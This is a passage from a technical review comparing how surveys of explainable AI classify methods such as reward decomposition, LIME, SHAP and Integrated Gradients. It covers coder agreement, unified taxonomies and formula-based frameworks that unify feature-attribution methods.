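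The method isn't clearly an intrinsic model either. The component values determine the robot's choice, so they can't misrepresent it as LIME's weights can. But a neural network produces each value, and the manager cannot tell from the network why the short aisle scores −4 for falls. The method fits better in Bekkemoen's separate group for systems that designers modify before training.

The surveys also disagree about scope. Puiutta and Veith call reward decomposition global, while Krajna and colleagues call it local. This is the only cell in which the two surveys contradict each other. Different definitions can't explain the contradiction, because Krajna and colleagues take their definitions of local and global from Puiutta and Veith.

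The output favours "local". As Qing and colleagues describe it, the basic explanation compares two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in one state $s$ by subtracting their values for each component $c$:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2).$$

When there are many components, a shorter version of the explanation lists only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages. When the robot goes the long way, the 4 points gained on falls only equal the 4 lost on moves, so the short version must also include deliveries. Both the full and short versions explain a single choice. A manager would have to inspect many states to get an overview of the policy, although the best argument for calling the method "global" is that the same components exist in every state. Saulières and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* also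 treat reward decomposition as an explanation of single actions.

### Named subtasks and causal diagrams

Shu and colleagues trained an agent to find, pick up and stack coloured blocks in the game Minecraft. The policy for a complex task such as "stack blue" uses policies for simpler tasks, such as "find blue", "get blue" and "put blue". The agent can use its skills only through these task descriptions, so an observer who sees the current description knows what the agent is trying to do.

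The first two surveys call the method "intrinsic" and Saulières calls it "understandable by form", which mean the same thing here. The surveys differ on scope. Puiutta and Veith, and Krajna and colleagues, label the method local, whereas Saulières lists it as an explanation of the policy. Both labels are defensible because the method provides two explanations. The current description, "get blue", explains what the agent is doing now, and the hierarchy of tasks shows how its policy is organised. Saulières classifies by the main result, the policy.

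Krajna and colleagues justify the label "local" by saying that hierarchical policies explain only the current goal, not the global policy. But they label the other hierarchical method in their table "global". This method, Dot-to-Dot by Beyret and colleagues, has a high-level agent that sets subgoals for a low-level one. Krajna and colleagues list it under the same heading as Shu's method, whereas Milani and colleagues group it with methods that decompose the reward, because it can show the value of each subtask as a heat map over the environment.

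Almost every survey puts the causal diagram of Madumal and colleagues under a different heading, but most of these placements are compatible. Milani and colleagues sort by the source of the explanation, which is a model of how actions affect the environment. Saulières sorts by what the user learns, which is the future states an action should bring about. Qing and colleagues record that a separate reasoning mechanism generates the explanation, and file the method under counterfactuals because it can explain why the agent did not do something else. An attribute scheme with columns for source, content and mechanism could hold all three entries.

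For timing, Krajna and colleagues label the original method post-hoc but its sequel, on "distal explanations", intrinsic. Saulières, however, reports that both methods rely on a hand-defined causal model. If both labels are right, the methods must differ in some other way, which the table does not show.

### Disagreements about facts

Puiutta and Veith are more likely to have made a factual error in classifying Hein and colleagues' evolved equation, which they list as post-hoc, alongside trees that imitate a network. According to Saulières, the procedure generates the policy itself, using a model of the environment and genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate equations. If so, there is no opaque policy for the equation to imitate. Milani and colleagues and Qing and colleagues agree that the procedure learns a readable policy directly. Hein and colleagues published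 more than one paper on the idea, but this doesn't explain the difference, since Qing and colleagues put both a 2018 and a 2019 paper under self-explainable policies.

All five surveys treat another method from the same group as readable by design. It learns a policy as a set of fuzzy if-then rules, in which a condition can hold to some degree. The rules are the only policy, they control the agent, and they were readable from the start, so the method is readable by design under every version of the distinction.

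The surveys also conflict on the number of agents, which should be easier to determine than timing or scope. Milani and colleagues left out multi-agent methods, but they discuss five of the eight works that Krajna and colleagues label multi-agent: PIRL, Madumal's causal diagram, a method that makes saliency maps for players of Atari games, a system for urban driving, and EDGE, which finds the steps in an episode that most affected the final reward.

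Surveys may label some methods differently because they mean different things by "multi-agent." Saulières, for instance, illustrates EDGE with a game of Pong. A survey could call EDGE multi-agent because the game has two players, or single-agent because the technique explains only one of them. The multi-agent label is harder to justify for PIRL, whose task, as Puiutta and Veith describe it, was to steer a car around a track as fast as possible. A company looking for methods to use with a fleet of robots would have to check each paper before relying on the labels in this column.

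### The same conflicts among classifiers

Speith found similar conflicts over methods for explaining classifiers. The table shows how four of the papers he reviewed classify six of the seven methods he compared.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | surrogate model | explanation by simplification | feature importance, by perturbation | surrogate |
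| SHAP | feature-oriented | feature relevance | feature importance, by perturbation | – |
| TCAV | concept model | – | – | meta-explanation |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | local explanation | example-based | – |
| DeepLIFT | – | feature relevance | feature importance, by perturbation | leveraging structure |
| Integrated Gradients | – | feature relevance | feature importance, by gradient | local perturbation |

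SHAP is classified the most consistently. The three headings it appears under are synonyms, and it produces only scores for the input features. LIME, like Shu's agent, has two outputs, so authors can classify it by either its surrogate model or its scores.

Speith found no overlap in how the surveys classified TCAV and counterfactual explanations. TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, measures how far a concept such as "striped" influences an image classifier's decision that a picture shows a zebra. The label "concept model" refers to TCAV's use of concepts to explain decisions, while "meta-explanation" refers to its method of combining measurements from many pictures into one score. For counterfactuals, "local" refers to the scope of the explanation and "example-based" to its form. For instance, a bank could show a refused applicant an altered version of her own case that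 would have succeeded. Belle and Papantonis classify counterfactuals as local explanations in their overview but describe them in their section on simplification.

Two surveys appear to contradict each other on DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, even though both classify the methods by how they work. McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT perturbs the input and Integrated Gradients does not, while Samek and Müller say the reverse, as Speith points out.

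The formula for Integrated Gradients shows how this could happen. For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a neutral reference input $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

For the loan applicant, $x'$ might be an average applicant. The method moves in small steps from the average applicant to the real one and adds up the gradient for each feature along the way. It therefore uses both altered inputs and the network's gradients. DeepLIFT mixes approaches in a similar way. It compares each unit's activity for the real input with its activity for a reference input, then passes the differences back through the network's layers.

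Both headings are therefore partly right for both methods, and the papers contradict each other because each gives only one heading. Classifying methods by two yes-or-no attributes, "uses altered inputs" and "uses the model's internals", would give both the same values. LIME would differ from them on the second attribute, which is the one that matters to someone without access to the network.

None of these headings indicates a method's output format. Vilone and Longo classify DeepLIFT as visual and SHAP as numerical, although both produce importance scores.

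### Whether one category per method is enough

Qing and colleagues complain that the categories of Milani and colleagues overlap. They say that policies written as programs belong under feature importance but also explain long-term behaviour, which is a separate category. They also say that methods that summarise an agent's behaviour with selected experiences do much the same as methods that identify important training data, which Milani and colleagues put in a different category.

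In 2022, Milani and colleagues discussed PIRL among converted policies, not among those that an agent learns directly in readable form. They classify converting a network into a program as feature importance, but converting a network with memory into a small state machine as a policy-level explanation. Both conversions produce a readable stand-in for the whole policy. Saulières classifies both as surrogate models and separates them only by form, with programs in one group and graphs in another.

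Milani and colleagues anticipated the second objection. They distinguish policy summaries from training-data methods by purpose and unit. A summary describes long-term behaviour through whole stretches of activity, while training-data methods pick out individual steps that influenced what the agent learned. The distinction is real, but authors can easily apply it differently. Milani and colleagues place Gottesman and colleagues' method, which finds influential steps in recorded data, in the training-data group, while Saulières places it among the policy summaries.

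Qing and colleagues set a rule of one category per method, chosen by its main objective and implementation, but they break it by listing linear model U-trees under both "agent model" and "state". This method imitates an agent's value estimates with a decision tree. It fits both categories because the tree is a readable model of the agent, and the formulas in its leaves show which features of the current state matter most.

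A symbolic planning method by Lyu and colleagues appears under both "reward" and "task" because it divides a task into subtasks and designs a reward for completing each one. Qing and colleagues also cite two works as examples of task explanation in their advice on choosing a method, but list both under reward shaping in their table.

The rule has two weaknesses. It doesn't specify whether objective or implementation takes priority when they point to different categories, and a method may have two objectives of similar importance. Saulières's rule of sorting by the main result has the second weakness but not the first, and Saulières makes exceptions openly. A method by Rietz and colleagues that combines a hierarchical policy with reward decomposition is listed both as an explanation of the policy and as an explanation of actions. Readers can find it under either heading, but the category totals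 add up to more than the number of papers.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Researchers in other fields often check a set of categories by having two people, called coders, classify the same items independently. The share of items on which they agree is easy to calculate but flatters them, because two coders who guessed would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

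Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

As an invented example, suppose two coders sort 20 methods into intrinsic and post-hoc, with these results:

| | Coder B: intrinsic | Coder B: post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: intrinsic | 6 | 3 |
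| Coder A: post-hoc | 3 | 8 |

They agree on 14 of 20 methods, so $p_o$ is 0.70. Each coder uses "intrinsic" 9 times and "post-hoc" 11 times, so

$$p_e = \left(\tfrac{9}{20}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{11}{20}\right)^2 = 0.505, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.39 .$$

Although the coders agreed on 70% of the methods, they achieved only about two fifths of the possible improvement over chance. Work on improving the definitions could start with the six disputed methods. If most of these were programs or trees that imitate a network, for example, the coders would need a rule for cases like PIRL.

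Neither the five surveys in the crosswalk nor Speith's review appears to report a figure of this kind. Puiutta and Veith state that their classification is based on their own understanding of the papers. Saulières and Speith each wrote their survey alone, so they would have needed someone else as a second coder.

The published tables allow a rough comparison. The surveys by Puiutta and Veith and by Krajna and colleagues have ten methods in common and use the same attributes. They agree on the timing of all ten, classifying three as intrinsic and seven as post-hoc, so kappa is 1. They agree on the scope of seven and contradict each other outright only on reward decomposition. Puiutta and Veith list the remaining two methods as both global and local, while Krajna and colleagues give each only one of these values.

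If "both" counts as a third value, chance agreement on scope is 0.36 and kappa is about 0.53. Kappa is higher than in the invented example, although raw agreement is again 0.70, because coders are less likely to agree by chance when they spread their answers over three values. With only ten methods, a single classification can change kappa substantially. If both surveys had classified reward decomposition as local, kappa would have been about 0.69.

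These figures probably overstate how well the definitions work. Krajna and colleagues had read the earlier survey and cite it for their definitions, so they did not classify the methods independently. The two surveys may also agree on an incorrect label. For example, the perfect score for timing includes the questionable "post-hoc" label that both give to reward decomposition.

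## Building one taxonomy from many surveys

Comparing surveys two at a time takes more and more work as their number grows, because ten surveys form 45 pairs. With a common taxonomy, ten translations would be enough. Schwalbe and Finzel tried to build one from the categories of more than 70 surveys. (Saulières also started from earlier surveys, but mainly to find papers on explanation methods.)

### From search terms to a tree

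Schwalbe and Finzel first searched Google Scholar using combinations of three kinds of words: names for machine learning, such as "DNN" (deep neural network); words for explanation, such as "interpret"; and words that suggest a taxonomy, such as "framework", "toolbox" or "guide". They read the first 300 titles for each search and the abstracts of promising papers, then followed the references to further reviews. In a second round, they used the broader phrases "XAI" and "XAI survey" to find surveys that use a taxonomy without highlighting it. This round produced about as many papers as the first.

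Schwalbe and Finzel collected the properties that the surveys use to describe explanation methods. The surveys dated from 2010 to early 2021, most of them from 2019 or later. Speith had looked for distinctions shared by the eleven papers he reviewed, and found only three. Schwalbe and Finzel also kept attributes that appear in a single survey, because each detailed survey had attributes that the others lacked.

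The next step was to join synonyms so that readers can find the same category in surveys that name it differently. For example, some surveys call model-agnostic methods "pedagogical" or "black-box", and model-specific methods "decompositional" or "white-box". Methods called "hybrid", "eclectic" or "grey-box" fall between the two, using some of the model's intermediate outputs but not its full architecture.

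Schwalbe and Finzel give no rule for deciding when two words are synonyms, and some of their mergers remove a useful distinction. The merged taxonomy treats "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as one term, though authors often use "fidelity" for how well a complete stand-in model matches the original and "faithfulness" for how well explanations in general do. It also applies "surrogate" to any helper model, including one that only scores the inputs, because such models are often hard to tell apart from complete stand-ins. Since Schwalbe and Finzel think all post-hoc methods use a helper model, "surrogate" becomes almost a synonym for "post-hoc".

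Finally, Schwalbe and Finzel arranged the attributes in the order in which someone would build an explanation system. The first main branch, problem definition, covers the task and how understandable the model already is. The second covers the explainer, meaning whatever produces the explanation. They treat it as a mathematical function with an input, an output and formal constraints, and also cover how it interacts with the user. The third contains metrics, grouped by whether measuring them requires no people, people doing a simplified task, or people using the real system.

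The number of surveys that use an attribute is weak evidence of its importance. Schwalbe and Finzel note that many later surveys built on Lipton's short 2018 taxonomy, so several surveys may have taken the same distinction from one source.

### One branch in full

The part of the tree that describes an explainer's output looks like this:

- **Object of explanation:** the model's processing, its inner representations, its development during training, its uncertainty, or the data
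- **Output type:** example, counterfactual or other contrastive example, prototype, feature importance, rules, projection of the data into fewer dimensions, plot of one feature's effect, graph, or a combination
- **Presentation**
  - *Form:* visual, textual, auditory, or a combination
  - *Information units:* raw features, derived features, features with a meaning for people, or abstract features such as generated prototypes; also whether they include interactions between features
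  - *Accessibility:* how much effort the explanation demands of its reader
  - *Privacy:* whether the explainer removes or anonymises sensitive information

Separating output type from form removes one conflict between surveys. Vilone and Longo label DeepLIFT "visual" and SHAP "numerical", which makes the two methods look unrelated. In the merged tree, both have the output type "feature importance", whatever form the scores take.

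Information units matter because people spot mistakes more easily when an explanation uses familiar terms. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others because hospitals had treated them promptly and many had survived. Physicians quickly understood the flaw because the explanation named asthma. They would have had more trouble with a score for an internal unit of a neural network.

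The branch works less well for reinforcement learning, although Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed two surveys on that subject, one by Puiutta and Veith and one by Heuillet and colleagues. A saliency map for the warehouse robot fits under "processing" and "feature importance". But the explanation that the long way saves 4 points on falls has no obvious place, because the objects of explanation include neither rewards nor sequences of actions. Schwalbe and Finzel list classification, regression, clustering, and detecting or outlining objects in images as typical tasks.

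### How the table of methods is filled

Schwalbe and Finzel picked more than 50 explanation methods for their diversity and recency, and used each to illustrate part of the tree. They then gave each method a row in a table with the seven attributes they considered most significant in the literature. Here are five of the rows, with the abbreviations written out:

| Method | Task | Model-agnostic | Timing | Scope | Object | Form | Output type |
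|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | classification | yes | post-hoc | local | processing | visual | feature importance, contrastive |
| ProtoPNet | image classification | no | self-explaining | local | processing, representation | visual | prototype, feature importance |
| TCAV | any | no | post-hoc | global | representation | visual | feature importance |
| DeepRED | classification | no | post-hoc | global | processing | symbolic | rules |
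| Integrated Hessians | classification | no | post-hoc | local | processing | visual | feature importance |

ProtoPNet is an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with typical examples, so it can show that a bird's beak looks like a sparrow's. A "self-explaining" model produces such explanations along with its answers. DeepRED extracts rules from a neural network layer by layer, and Integrated Hessians measures how much changing one feature alters the influence of another.

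The table leaves out some of the tree's finer distinctions. In the text, DeepRED is the example of a hybrid method, but the table can only show that it isn't model-agnostic. Integrated Hessians has the same values in the table as six other methods, including Integrated Gradients, even though Integrated Gradients scores features one at a time and Integrated Hessians doesn't. The tree can include this difference under information units, but the table has no column for them.

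Some entries also contradict the text. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how a model's average output changes with one feature, and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows the change around a single case. The text correctly calls PDP global and ICE local, but the table reverses the labels, so a reader filtering it for global plots would find ICE and miss PDP. The text also states that transparent models are always model-specific, yet the table marks two interactive systems, Crayons and LearnWithME, as both transparent and model-agnostic. The table also lists SIDU twice. *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable AI*, the journal version of the survey, repeats these errors.

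### Testing the result against a general method

Nickerson and colleagues wanted researchers to build taxonomies with a repeatable procedure instead of improvising. They had reviewed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies, mostly of information systems or software, and could not identify the method used in 30 of them. According to Kundisch and colleagues, about two thirds of the taxonomies published in information systems research since 2013 follow the procedure, though not consistently.

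The designer first chooses a meta-characteristic, a broad property that reflects the taxonomy's purpose and from which every attribute must follow. The designer also sets stopping conditions in advance, then works in rounds. A round can start from a sample of objects, whose features the designer groups into attributes, or from proposed attributes, which the designer checks against objects. After each round, the designer checks whether the taxonomy meets the stopping conditions.

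Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective and five subjective conditions, in addition to their rule that each object has exactly one value per attribute. Schwalbe and Finzel did not set out to follow this procedure, but the conditions are a useful check on their work.

| Condition | Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy |
|---|---|
| One value per attribute for each method | not met: LIME, for example, has two output types |
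| A representative sample of methods | partly met: they chose the methods by hand, for diversity |
| At least one method for every value | not met: no method in the table explains uncertainty or uses sound |
| No duplicate values within an attribute | doubtful: the table separates trees from rules, but the text counts trees as rules |
| No changes in the last round (three conditions) | unclear: they do not report separate rounds |
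| Concise | met by the seven columns, but not by the full tree |
| Robust, meaning that it separates the objects well enough | only partly met: seven methods have identical rows |
| Extendible | met: adding a value or column leaves the others unchanged |

Some of these failures are easy to repair. Schwalbe and Finzel cite research on estimating a model's uncertainty, so they could add a method for that value. They could drop "auditory" until someone needs it. The identical rows are a more serious problem, because the table gives readers no reason to choose one of the seven methods over another.

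### A glossary for eight disciplines

Graziani and colleagues started with an online round table of 18 invited experts in April 2021. The resulting taxonomy covers machine learning, symbolic AI, law, ethics, cognitive psychology, sociology, labour rights and healthcare. People in different disciplines often meant different things by the same word. To explain the disagreement over "transparent", Graziani and colleagues compare an AI system to a car. Engineers think of the pistons and how they drive the engine, while lawmakers think of what a driver needs to know to start, steer and stop.

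Graziani and colleagues borrow their common definition of interpretability from mathematical logic, where one theory interprets another if a translation between them preserves the truth of every theorem. Under this definition, an AI system is interpretable if someone can translate its workings and outputs into language that people understand without affecting its validity. LIME would not meet a strict version of this definition because its weights only approximate the model. They therefore relax the definition to include approximations that preserve validity as far as possible.

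The glossary marks some definitions as "global", meaning common to the technical and social sciences, and others as specific to one field. For "interpretability", the EU law definition requires meaningful information about a system's logic and likely consequences, while the sociological definition requires a relationship of trust. The bank's small tree meets the common definition but would not meet the sociological one if the applicant distrusted the bank. These labels can prevent false matches between fields without forcing anyone to give up a definition.

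Applying the terms proved harder. Graziani and colleagues sort explanation methods into families and mark which of seven properties, such as interpretability and accountability, each family can provide. In the text, they recommend local methods for interpretability because these let users interpret a system's outputs, but in the table, none of the four local families is marked for interpretability, while five of the seven global families are.

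The two attempts at unification also define some terms in conflicting ways, so a reader of both papers still needs a mapping between their terms. If an explanation covers every applicant the bank refuses, Graziani and colleagues call it global because it covers a whole class of cases. Schwalbe and Finzel call an explanation global only if it holds for all possible inputs, including those of accepted applicants. They also use "interpretable by design" for models that are partly understandable and partly opaque, whereas Graziani and colleagues use it for systems that provide the translation themselves.

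Later authors have not settled on a common vocabulary either. The 2025 survey *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* explains how interpretable and explainable AI differ, then deliberately drops the distinction. Zhong (2026) reports in *GFGE* that authors still use the terms inconsistently.

### A taxonomy, a database and a decision tree

Speith first proposes a combined taxonomy. It keeps timing, scope and the models a method works on as separate attributes, and adds the method's functioning, its result and its output format. An attribute can have several values, so LIME's result is both a surrogate model and feature relevance, which settles most of the dispute over where LIME belongs. Speith also adds two output formats to Vilone and Longo's five. "Arguments" list what counted for and against a decision, and "model" is for methods that output a model, perhaps for another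 method to explain.

Giving a method several values for one attribute breaks Nickerson and colleagues' rule of one value per attribute. Yes-or-no attributes would satisfy the rule, but functioning, result and output format would then need 13 attributes instead of 3, even without a separate value for mixed formats. Nickerson and colleagues suggest an upper limit of about nine attributes for the whole taxonomy. It seems better to relax the rule than to triple the number of attributes.

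Even when a taxonomy allows several values, authors may choose different ones. Speith classifies counterfactual explanations and TCAV as feature relevance, and suggests dividing that category by the kind of feature, since TCAV uses user-defined concepts. But another author could reasonably add "examples" for counterfactuals, or use only "examples", as McDermid and colleagues did.

His second proposal is a database that would apply the taxonomy to as many methods as possible and let users search and sort them by any attribute. The Explainability Fact Sheets describe methods in more detail, but Speith wants users to be able to compare many at once. Mistakes such as the reversed labels for PDP and ICE would also be easier to correct in a database than in a published paper, provided that somebody maintains the database.

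The third proposal is a decision tree for choosing a method. Speith took the idea from Arya and colleagues at IBM, who organised a software toolkit around questions that developers might ask. The first question could be whether the AI system already exists. The bank's network does, so the bank needs a post-hoc method. Further questions could establish that the bank has to explain a single refusal to an applicant who wants to know what to change, which would lead to counterfactuals. If the bank were still designing its system, the first answer would lead to models like the small tree instead.

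Arya and colleagues ask each question only once, but Speith would let questions recur on different branches, so that several routes could lead to the same method. He also suggests separate decision trees for different fields, because some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake. All three proposals rely on the same labels. If the database wrongly listed a method as model-agnostic, the decision tree would recommend it to people who can't use it.

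### What an empty cell can mean

A shared taxonomy lets readers search for methods by the properties they need. Suppose the bank can see only its network's inputs and outputs, and wants to give each refused applicant a rule instead of a list of scores. It needs a post-hoc, model-agnostic, local method that produces rules, and the only one in Schwalbe and Finzel's table is LIME-Aleph. LIME-Aleph works on tabular data and classifiers, so it could suit a loan model.

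Schwalbe and Finzel also hoped researchers would use the taxonomy to find combinations that few had considered. The table below counts their post-hoc methods for two types of output. It counts SIDU once and treats two bracketed marks for "global" as full marks.

| | Feature importance | Rules or trees |
|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic, local | 7 | 1 |
| Model-agnostic, global | 0 | 4 |
| Model-specific, local | 14 | 0 |
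| Model-specific, global | 6 | 4 |

The first zero appears because Schwalbe and Finzel label SHAP only as local, not because of a gap in research. Graziani and colleagues list SHAP among global methods for feature importance, and Saulières found six works that use it to explain a whole policy.

The second zero is harder to judge because nothing in the definitions rules out a model-specific method that produces a rule for one case. DeepRED's rules cover the whole model, but a clerk could pick out the one that applied to a particular applicant. Schwalbe and Finzel also list two self-explaining models with local, rule-like explanations, which the count leaves out because they aren't post-hoc. A researcher would have to search the literature before calling this a gap, and then show that somebody needs such a method.

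Other cells are empty by definition. A self-explaining model explains only its own answers, so it can't be a method that works on any model. The cell for transparent and model-agnostic methods should be empty for the same reason, but it contains Crayons and LearnWithME. Either their labels or Schwalbe and Finzel's rule about transparent models must be wrong, so filled cells can need checking too.

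Most cells will be empty however thoroughly researchers explore the field. Schwalbe and Finzel's table classifies 58 methods by applicability (two values), timing (four), scope (two), object (four) and output type (nine), which gives $2 \times 4 \times 2 \times 4 \times 9 = 576$ combinations. In their worked example, Nickerson and colleagues first classified three mobile phone applications (calls, messaging and television) by two attributes with two values each, so at least one of the four cells had to be empty.

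Nickerson and colleagues say that if no object has a particular value, such as "auditory", whoever is building the taxonomy should find an object that does or remove the value before finishing. A combination of values that no object has can stay, because they regard it as a possible opening for a new application.

### One taxonomy or many

Speith doubts that a single taxonomy can serve everyone. He argues that the field is so broad and complex that any scheme simple enough to use must leave something out. Nickerson and colleagues' procedure supports this view because a taxonomy's purpose determines its attributes. In their example, a taxonomy for technically minded buyers would sort computers by processing power, while one for buyers who care about applications would sort them by how people use them.

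Even those who try to unify the field make similar concessions. Schwalbe and Finzel accept that a different structure may suit parts of XAI better, and Graziani and colleagues say they don't want to impose one taxonomy over another.

People can classify methods by the same attributes without arranging them in the same tree. Speith describes separate attributes as "plug-and-play", because each user can add the ones they need. An engineer without access to a model's gradients could divide methods first by applicability, which would separate LIME from gradient-based saliency maps. A lawyer interested in a single refusal could divide them first by scope, which would keep LIME and saliency maps together. Both trees would use the same recorded attributes, so neither person would have to reclassify any methods.

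This answers the objection to a single tree, but people still have to agree on which attributes to share. A taxonomy's purpose helps its designer decide what to leave out. Schwalbe and Finzel wrote for beginners, practitioners and researchers, and their full tree is far too large for a table. A scheme for all of XAI would also need columns for rewards and sequences, which would be blank for every method that explains only classifiers.

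Attributes that don't depend on the user, such as whether a method needs gradients, are the easiest to share. Accessibility is harder to share because, as Schwalbe and Finzel acknowledge, it depends heavily on who receives the explanation. A database could include it only by recording separate values for different audiences, such as a bank's engineers and its applicants.

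## Classifying methods by their mathematics

Even when surveys use the same attributes, someone has to decide whether LIME counts as a surrogate model, a source of importance scores or both. Some researchers avoid most of this judgment by writing one formula with a few open choices and showing that specific choices produce known methods. A method's place in the classification then follows from its definition, and anyone who disagrees can check the algebra.

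### A sum of scores

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, identified a class of methods that explain an output with the same kind of sum:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i .$$

As in LIME, on-off switches describe the case. $M$ is the number of switches, and $z'_i$ is 1 if switch $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The score $\phi_i$ is the amount switch $i$ adds, $\phi_0$ is the starting value with every switch off, and $g(z')$ is the explanation's estimate of the model's output. The refused applicant's scores were 0.45 for debt, 0.15 for the job and 0.10 for income. Added to a starting value of 0.15, they give the network's prediction of 0.85.

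Six methods fit this form: LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes an output back through a network's layers) and three that use Shapley values. The algebra also shows how methods are related, which a shared heading would not. For instance, layer-wise relevance propagation is DeepLIFT with every unit's reference activity set to zero.

Lundberg and Lee then proposed three properties that the scores from a method in this class should have. Local accuracy requires the starting value and the scores to add up to the model's output for the case. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that the case lacks. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

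Once the designer has decided what switching off each feature means, only Shapley values have all three properties. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the features, which join one at a time in every possible order, and each feature's score is the average change in the model's output when it joins.

Any other method in the class can therefore break local accuracy or consistency. LIME can because its usual weighting and complexity penalty are rules of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived a weighting that makes the same regression return Shapley values when there is no penalty, and called the result Kernel SHAP. LIME and Kernel SHAP differ mainly in how much weight they give each altered copy, although surveys often put LIME and SHAP under different headings.

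### Three choices about missing features

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) unifies 26 methods that all measure the effect of removing some of a model's features. Three choices specify each method.

The first choice is how to remove a feature. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the method has to replace it with something, such as a zero, a grey patch or values from other cases. The model's output with only the features in the set $S$ is $F(x_S)$. The second choice is which behaviour to measure, written $u(S)$. It could be the prediction for one applicant, the error of that prediction or the average error over all applicants. The third choice is how to summarise the results. Twenty features form more than a million sets, so the method has to condense $u$ into one score per feature or a short list of features.

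| Method | How it removes a feature | What it watches | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | sets it to zero | one prediction | change when one feature is missing |
| LIME for images | puts in a default value | one prediction | weights of a fitted additive model |
| LIME for tables | draws a replacement that depends on the original value | one prediction | weights of a fitted additive model |
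| SHAP | averages over values from the data | one prediction | Shapley values |
| Permutation test | averages over values from the data | error over the data set | change when one feature is missing |
| SAGE | averages over values from the data | error over the data set | Shapley values |

Whether a method is local or global follows from the model behavior it explains, so an author no longer assigns that label separately. SHAP is local and SAGE is global. A SAGE score is exactly the average, over the data set, of the scores from LossSHAP, a local method that explains the error of single predictions.

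A combination that no existing method uses is also easier to interpret than an empty cell in Schwalbe and Finzel's table, because the choices are independent and any combination specifies a method. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way.

The three choices don't uniquely identify every method. L2X and REAL-X, which both select a small set of features, share all three but give different explanations because they train their helper models differently. LIME for tables only partly fits the definition. Its replacement for the applicant's income still depends on her real income, so Covert and colleagues argue that it doesn't fully remove the feature.

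### One function, two sets of scores

Suppose a model $f$ has two inputs and outputs 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. If both inputs are 1 and we remove an input by setting it to zero, the output is 1 with both inputs present and 0 with only one or neither.

Occlusion compares the full case with the case that lacks input $i$. If $D$ is the set of all features, the score is

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

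for each input. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can join. The first input adds nothing if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[u(\{1\}) - u(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[u(\{1,2\}) - u(\{2\})\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the second input also gets ½. Both calculations remove inputs in the same way and watch the same output. They differ only in how they summarise the results.

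Suppose a bank refuses applicants only if they have both high debt and a short time in their job. Occlusion gives each factor a score of 1, meaning that fixing either one would reverse the refusal, so its scores add up to 2. The scores of ½ divide the refusal between the factors and add up to the output of 1, as local accuracy requires.

LIME's regression can produce either result. If it uses only the full case and the copies with one input missing, each weight is 1. If it counts all four combinations equally, each weight is ½, but the fitted model then predicts 0.75 for the full case instead of 1. An entry labeled only "LIME" therefore doesn't fully specify the method, because the user can set how much each combination counts.

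If instead either factor alone is enough for a refusal, removing one changes nothing, so occlusion gives each a score of 0, while the Shapley values are still ½ each. An applicant therefore can't tell from the Shapley values whether she has to fix one factor or both, because a single score per feature can't show how features combine.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) makes room for it by adding scores for groups of features, which measure synergy and redundancy. For two inputs, a simple interaction score is

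$$u(\{1,2\}) - u(\{1\}) - u(\{2\}) + u(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between two factors is 1 when a refusal needs both and −1 when either is enough. Including interactions makes an explanation longer, since ten features form 45 pairs.

### Two versions of SHAP

How a method removes features can matter as much as how it summarizes their influence. Suppose a network predicts 1 for applicants with high debt and 0 for everyone else, ignoring their district. In the bank's data, half of the applicants have high debt, and they are exactly the ones who live in the northern district. The prediction for a northern applicant with high debt is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the scores for debt and district must add up to the difference, ½.

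One version of SHAP fills in a missing debt with values from all applicants, whatever their district. Debt then scores ½ and district scores 0. The other version uses only values from applicants who match the features that aren't missing. Living in the north implies high debt, so debt and district then score ¼ each.

Covert and colleagues favour the second version, and prove that no other way of removing features is consistent with both the laws of probability and the distribution of the data. Other researchers prefer the first because it always gives a score of zero to a feature the model never uses. An engineer debugging the network probably wants that guarantee, while an auditor who suspects that debt is a proxy for district may learn more from the second. Both versions are post-hoc, local and usable on any model, so the usual attributes don't distinguish them.

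### Approximating the model near one case

Neither framework includes methods such as Integrated Gradients. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, cover several gradient methods by returning to the idea behind LIME, a simple model that imitates the original near one case:

$$g^* = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\mathrm{argmin}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

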